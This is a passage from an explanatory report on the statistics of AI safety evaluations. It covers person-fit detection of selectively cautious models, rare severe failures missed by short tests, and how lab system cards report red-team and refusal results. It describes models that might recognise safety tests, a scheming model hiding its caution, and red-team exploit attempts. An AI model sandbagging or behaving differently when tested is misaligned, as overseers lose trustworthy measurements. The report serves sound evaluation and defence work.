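| On every item | 35% |

Person-fit often misses a model that is cautious on every item, because such a model looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability. Comparing each model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs. The two methods together caught 94% to 97% of the runs of each kind.

The comparison helps only if the earlier estimate reflects the model's normal behaviour. A model that recognises every safety test would have been equally cautious in the earlier one, and neither method would detect this. The experiment also used models that followed an instruction to be cautious, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a scheming model might vary its responses in ways that are harder to detect.

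Person-fit also produces false alarms. If 5 of 100 models were selectively cautious, it would flag nearly all 5, plus 9 or 10 ordinary models, so it is better suited to choosing which models to re-examine than to accusing a developer of cheating. Some odd patterns may also come from the scoring. When the researchers collected responses from the same models again, the typical model's verdict changed on 2.8% of the Do-Not-Answer items but on 25% of the TruthfulQA items, where a small change in wording can move a response across the judge's threshold.

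### Rare and severe failures

A prompt that doesn't help rank models can still be the most important one in the test. Suppose one of 1,000 prompts asks for help with a nerve agent, and every model so far has refused it. A new model complies, but otherwise behaves like the safest models in the group. Its estimated overall ability would hardly change, but most readers would want to know about this failure before any other result.

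A short test will probably miss the nerve agent prompt. A random selection of 50 prompts has a 5% chance of including it, and an adaptive test has almost no chance, because the prompt has never separated any models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 items that had no valid answers or on which all the models performed the same. Spagliardi and colleagues dropped items with very little variation, and with 100 or more models their rule would also drop a prompt that only one model had failed.

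A prompt that models almost always resist has little chance of selection, even if it stays in the bank. If a = 2 and models of the relevant ability resist the prompt 99% of the time, its information is 0.04, compared with 1.0 for an equally discriminating prompt that they resist half of the time. The formula has no term for severity, so a prompt about insults and a prompt about nerve agents count equally if they have the same a and b.

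*CalibratedRubric* proposes a different objective for safety-critical questions, which is to minimise the expected cost of violations that nobody notices:

**expected cost = sum over items of (cost of the violation × probability that it goes unnoticed)**

The proposal is untested, because the benchmarks in that paper don't include estimates of how much harm each violation would cause. A red team can approximate it without exact estimates by keeping a fixed list of prompts about the most severe harms, sending all of them to every model several times, and reporting the failures individually. Adaptive testing can then reduce the number of other prompts needed.

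A short test also has the limits of the full one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a short test can match a benchmark's full score even if that score is a poor guide to how a model behaves once deployed, and that prompts that distinguish between today's models may not distinguish between later ones. Spagliardi and colleagues note that a model may resist direct requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in a document. They tested only single exchanges, with no agents.

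Short tests may also lose their value faster than long ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed 25-item tests, one for each of their factors, which ranked held-out models with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. A developer could train a model to handle 75 published prompts much more easily than 5,000. The maintainers of such a test would have to keep replacing its prompts and calibrate each new one on many models before using it.

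## What laboratories' evaluation reports state and leave out

The calculations in the running example start from the full table of labels, but most readers see only a system card or model card, the report that an AI company publishes with a new model. The report summarizes thousands of labels as a few percentages. To judge how well one of those percentages generalizes beyond the test, a reader needs to know how many scenarios, prompts, responses and judges it is based on.

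Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a useful case because it covers many kinds of test and gives margins of error for many of the results. The two names refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards around it. The card dates from September 1, and version 5.2 followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These are some of the tests of Fable 5.1:

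| Test | What the card says about its size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | 16 policy areas, seven languages | 94.67% of responses harmless (±0.73%) |
| Conversations about influence operations | 16 scenarios, 10 conversations each | Rates in a chart |
| Automated attacks on the cybersecurity safeguards | Up to 400 calls to the model, 8 runs per model | About as robust as Fable 5 |
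| Red team from Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| Red team from 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that could be weaponised |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, in chat | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful information for 2 dual-use queries |

(A dual-use query has both legitimate and harmful uses.)

Anthropic warns in its card that results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because the tests have changed, so rates in the same table are comparable but rates from different cards may not be. It also warns that each kind of harmful conversation has its own scoring guide, so scores for different kinds shouldn't be compared. The card reports the model's behaviour separately for the API and for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product.

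The September card's section on harmful requests doesn't include the number of prompts or explain how Anthropic calculated the ± figures. Anthropic describes the section's methods as largely similar to those in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. Readers who have only the September card can still infer a lot from the ± figures.

### Reconstructing one interval

In the test on suicide and self-harm, one language model plays a user who talks with the model under test. Anthropic's policy experts specify the user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the messages. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout:

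| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14%) | 94% (±7%) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (±9%) | 90% (±9%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10%) | 90% (±6%) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14%) | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (±14%) | – |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. Claude.ai has one, and Mythos 5 isn't available there.

Suppose that ±14% is half the width of a 95% interval and that the conversations are independent. The number of conversations behind Fable 5.1's 60% is then:

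**n = 0.60 × 0.40 × (1.96 / 0.14)² ≈ 47**

Any number of conversations from about 44 to 51 would fit the rounded margin. Fifty is the most likely, because all the percentages for the Fable and Mythos models are even, as shares of 50 conversations must be, and a standard t-interval for 50 independent conversations reproduces each of their margins. The API margins for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 fit 100 conversations. Anthropic combines results with and without extended reasoning for models that offer both, which could explain the doubling.

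The close match suggests that Anthropic counted each conversation as an independent observation, although the numbers are rounded and another method could give the same margins. If Anthropic did count them this way, the margins do not account for conversations sharing a scenario. Anthropic's influence-operations test uses each scenario for ten conversations. If the self-harm test did the same, its 50 conversations would come from five scenarios.

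The next table gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, around 60% under different assumptions. The first column is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations from the same scenario.

| Correlation | These scenarios only | New scenarios, tested with 5 × 10 conversations | New scenarios, tested with 10 × 5 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 19 | 16 |
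| 0.3 | 11 | 26 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 32 | 24 |

With any correlation above zero, ±14 is too wide a margin for a claim about these particular scenarios and too narrow for a claim about others like them. The margins in the third column are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if the correlation were known. An analyst who had to estimate the spread from five scenarios would multiply the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96, which would widen the margin of 26 points to 37.

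### Conclusions that the missing figures block

The card describes Fable 5.1 as comparable overall to Mythos 5 on this subject and gives the two API rates, 60% and 54%. Combining their margins of error puts the difference between about −14 and 26 points, so we can't tell from the rates whether the model improved. Results by scenario might narrow that interval if both models faced the same scenarios. Comparing the models scenario by scenario would remove only the variation due to scenario difficulty, because the simulated user responds to what each model says, and after the first few messages the two models are answering different prompts.

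A reader also can't tell from the 60% how the failures were spread across scenarios. Fable 5.1 might have handled three scenarios perfectly and failed every conversation in two others, or it might have failed 40% of the conversations in each of the five. A developer could fix the first problem by working on two situations, while the second would suggest that the model's judgement is unreliable across the whole subject. Anthropic's experts do describe the failures, reporting that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, always within responses that discouraged it.

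The rate rose from 60% on the API to 94% on Claude.ai, with an interval of about 18 to 50 points for the difference. Correlation within scenarios wouldn't widen the interval for a claim about these scenarios, so we can still conclude that Claude.ai's system prompt almost certainly helped on them. It is harder to establish that the prompt would help as much on new scenarios. If there were five scenarios and the prompt helped in every one, a sign-flip test on the five differences still couldn't give a p-value below 0.06.

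Anthropic revised the prompt before launch to correct weaknesses that its experts had noticed, and the Claude.ai results come from a near-final version. If the experts noticed those weaknesses in the same scenarios that produced the 94% score, that score partly measures how well the prompt fits the test. Testing the prompt on a few scenarios that its writers hadn't seen would settle this.

The 100% result for Fable 5 is reported without a margin of error. With no failures in 50 conversations, the true failure rate could still be about 7%.

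### "Within the margin of error"

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's results in conversations about child safety were within the margin of error of recent models' results. On the API, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of conversations (±6%), compared with 89% (±5%) for Mythos 5. The difference of 5 points has an interval from about −3 to 13, which is consistent with both no change and a drop of 13 points.

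Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, uses the phrase again, reporting that election-integrity results were slightly lower than for Opus 5 but within the margin of error. Almost any regression would fall within the margin of error if the test were small enough, so the result is less reassuring than readers will tend to think. As with any claim of equivalence, the laboratory needs to decide before the test how large a decline it would tolerate.

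### A small drop in the average

The single-request test is large enough that sampling error is a minor concern. Fable 5.1's rate on the API was 94.67%, 1.67 points below Opus 5's. The published margins give an interval of about 0.9 to 2.4 points for the difference, so chance in sampling the responses doesn't explain the gap.

Anthropic adds that most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances, a detail that matters more than the average. If the 16 policy areas have equal numbers of prompts, an overall gap of 1.67 points adds up to 26.7 points across the areas, and illegal substances account for more than half of that. The harmless rate for illegal substances would then have been over 13 points lower than Opus 5's, or over about 7 points lower if that area had twice its equal share of the prompts. The card gives separate rates for child safety, self-harm and disordered eating,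 but its discussion of this gap doesn't give the rate for illegal substances.

The report explains that when the model failed, it typically refused the explicit request and then supplied related practical detail in the name of reducing harm. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counts many such responses as failures even if they discourage drug use. Some readers would count them as good advice, so part of the drop may depend on the success criterion.

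Policy areas are also clearly suited to fixed effects. The 16 areas come from Anthropic's own usage policy, and the useful result is a rate for each one rather than a generalisation to other areas the company might have written.

The margin of ±0.73% is puzzling. With the formula that fits the conversation tests, it would imply about 3,600 responses. But the margins for Fable 5.1's results on child safety, self-harm and disordered eating imply about 5,700 responses for those three areas alone, and the margin on Claude.ai (±0.08%) implies roughly 28,000 overall. Anthropic may have calculated this one figure differently, for instance with a formula that allows for grouping, or it may be a misprint. One sentence stating the number of responses and the formula would remove the doubt.

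### How many attacks succeeded

The external red-teaming results show how much a count can depend on the definition of success. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, tried to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for publicly documented software vulnerabilities, and reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts:

| What counts as a success | Number |
|---|---|
| The red team reported a candidate break | 11 |
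| The same, leaving out a case of finding and patching a vulnerability | 10 |
| A working exploit resulted, with help from a second, weaker model | 4 |
| Fable 5.1 produced a complete working exploit by itself | 0 |

Each row addresses a reasonable question, and because the card describes the cases, readers can choose the row that fits their own threat model. An attacker can easily use two models, so the third row seems at least as relevant as the last. Anthropic plays down these four cases because the second model supplied the critical steps each time, and because Anthropic expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided. This would be a strong argument if someone tested it, for example by having the red team spend the same number of hours with the weaker model alone. That test would give the baseline that Chouldechova and colleagues found missing from other attack studies.

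The 6,500 requests produced no complete exploits, but a rate per request would be misleading because the requests were successive attempts on a limited set of tasks by people who learned as they went. For a claim about new tasks, the sample size is closer to the number of tasks. If there were ten tasks and none yielded an exploit, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 28%, compared with less than 0.06% if every request were treated as an independent trial.

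Gray Swan's chat test is easier to interpret because it has a fixed number of queries. Its attacker got useful information for none of the 100 harmful queries and 2 of the 100 dual-use ones. If the queries are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are 0% to 3.7% and 0.6% to 7.0%. A reader can calculate these intervals from the four published numbers, but they would be too narrow if the queries came in groups of related queries.

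Anthropic also runs its own automated attacker against the cybersecurity safeguards. The attacker is notified when the safeguards block it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Since the previous report, Anthropic had removed two tasks and added seven, so it retested four models on the new set. It also standardised on eight runs per model to narrow the error bars. Extra runs can't show how the safeguards would perform against kinds of attack outside the five categories the card lists. Anthropic would need more tasks to test those.

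In ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn 869 known vulnerabilities into working exploits, a judge checks that each exploit used the intended vulnerability. Anthropic states that this judge is always the same model as the one under test, so judges are nested in models. If one model seems to produce more valid exploits than another, it may be better at writing them or more lenient in approving them, and no analysis of these verdicts alone can separate the two explanations. An automatic check that the exploit captured a secret file limits this problem, because the judge decides only among exploits that worked. Having every judge assess every model's exploits would make the design crossed.

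### Comparing one laboratory with another

Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each company chooses its own attacks and stopping rules. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* makes such a comparison for older models. It describes campaigns of 200 attack attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, and single attempts followed by repeated patching for GPT-5. Its table lists a 4.7% first-attempt success rate in coding for Opus 4.5 beside a rate of 89% for GPT-5 before patching.

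The two percentages describe different attacks and different stages of development. For Opus 4.5 alone, a 4.7% success rate on the first attempt could mean anything from 4.7% to nearly 100% after 200 attempts, depending on how much the attacks vary. VentureBeat acknowledges that metrics and methods differ between companies, but takes a gap in the results as a sign that Anthropic's agents are better protected against instructions hidden in tool outputs. That may be true, but these figures are poor evidence for it.

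Comparisons within a company can be sounder. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company reused the refusal test it had introduced for Grok 4, which measures willingness to help with serious crimes. Reusing prompts gives a crossed design, because successive models answer the same ones. But developers learn from each round, and a test that guides the next model's training gradually becomes a regression test. Reporting results separately for old and newly written prompts could help.

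Reports can also change after publication. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that the company may update its cards, for example with new evaluation results. Anyone who quotes a rate from such a card should give the card's date and version.

When failures are rare, a large number of tasks can make a result look more precise than it is. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the number of flags. If the flags are independent, a fall from 20 to 10 would have a p-value of about 0.1, while a fall from 200 to 100 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the flags might not be independent, since one unusual project could set off many of them.

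OpenAI deserves credit for discussing a limit that no uncertainty interval would show. Its system card for Astra explains how the alignment tests relate to the model's training and how the model's awareness of being evaluated limits how far the results apply to other situations.

An outside tester can avoid some of the problems of comparing models from different companies by giving every model the same prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of common attack techniques. The index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Using the same prompts makes the comparison much fairer than one assembled from system cards. However, developers may have trained on the public evaluations. Readers also need the component scores to tell an overcautious model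 from a permissive one.

### What reporting standards ask for

System cards are at least as good as the research literature in this respect, and Anthropic's is probably better than most of it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only about 16% used statistical methods when comparing models.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it report, among other things, the number of test items, how they graded the responses, and the uncertainty in the results. For red-teaming data, a report also needs the number of scenarios and, as NIST advises, the scope of each claim.

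A report should also state what result would have changed the decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model hadn't reached the higher of the company's two biology thresholds, but he asks what kind of higher number would have triggered it. The passages he quotes include ratings of the participants' reports and estimates of how long the work would have taken without the model. Unless the company names a limit in advance, readers can't tell whether a result was close to it or compare a confidence interval with it.

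The same passages show the benefit of printing counts. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. Readers can calculate from these counts an interval of about 57% to 93%, assuming the participants were independent. But the participants seem to have worked in teams, and teammates who shared an experience would tend to give the same answer. Readers could check whether they did if the answers were grouped by team.

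### Reasons for withholding prompts

Laboratories have good reasons not to publish everything. A prompt that reliably gets dangerous instructions from one model may work on others, and some tests involve material that nobody should circulate, such as the requests about child sexual abuse in xAI's refusal test. Publishing prompts also shortens a test's useful life, since developers can train on them, deliberately or because they end up in text collected from the web.

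Privacy is another reason. For some cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had a language model grade a sample of real users' traffic, using aggregation meant to protect the users. Publishing those conversations would remove that protection, and even describing individual tasks in detail might identify a customer.

Releasing item-level data also takes staff time. Someone has to check that the file contains no dangerous text, document the columns and answer questions, often just before a launch. A red team looking for a single serious failure may have no table to release, but it can still report the hours spent, the number of requests and the outcome of each candidate break, as Trajectory Labs' results do.

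These arguments justify keeping the prompts and responses secret, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the numbers, which the laboratory needs anyway to calculate its percentages.

### Figures that don't reveal the prompts

In the running example, the red team could replace each scenario, prompt and rater with a code and publish any of the following:

| Figures | Size | What a reader could calculate |
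|---|---|---|
| Successes and labels for each scenario and model | 20 rows | The difference between A and B for new scenarios, with its standard error of about 2.2 points |
| Successes and labels for each rater and model | 6 counts | Whether one rater accounts for the difference |
| The judge's verdicts against human labels, for each model | 4 counts per model | Rates corrected for false alarms and missed successes |
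| Variance components and how they were estimated | 8 numbers | Approximate intervals for any of the four scopes, and the best design for the next test |
| Successful labels for each response, grouped by prompt | 2,000 rows | The interval for these 200 prompts, and how success grows over repeated tries |
| The whole table of coded labels | 6,000 rows | All of the above except the correction for judge errors, and any other statistical model |

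The first row would give readers the most information for the effort. Twenty pairs of counts would fit on half a page, and a reader could apply Miller's clustered formula to them without fitting a regression. For the self-harm test, a few counts per model would remove most of the guesswork about the ±14-point margin.

Variance components are compact, but they depend on the laboratory's statistical model, which readers can't check without the data. A laboratory that publishes only the components should therefore also report the model's equation and the number of levels of each factor.

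The counts for the judge have to include unflagged responses too. They would be especially informative where the grading is deliberately strict, as in Anthropic's single-request test. If the human labels recorded results under both the strict criterion and a looser one, readers who disagree with the strict criterion could use the counts to estimate how many failures would remain under the looser one.

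Even coded results carry some risk, because attackers could learn where a model is weakest if the scenarios have recognisable names, and a rare failure in a small category might point to a particular technique. The laboratory can reduce this risk by identifying sensitive scenarios only by code or by merging the smallest scenarios. Anthropic has already stated in words that Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 in conversations about tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Attackers would learn little more from counts for coded scenarios, but everyone else would learn how large the declines were.

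The codes are more useful if they stay the same from one report to the next. Readers could then calculate the difference between two models on the prompts that both received, leaving out those the laboratory added or dropped. They could also see whether a new model improved mainly on prompts its developers had used before. A laboratory could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each prompt, made with a secret key so that nobody can test guesses against it. An auditor with the key and the prompts could later confirm that the wording hadn't changed.
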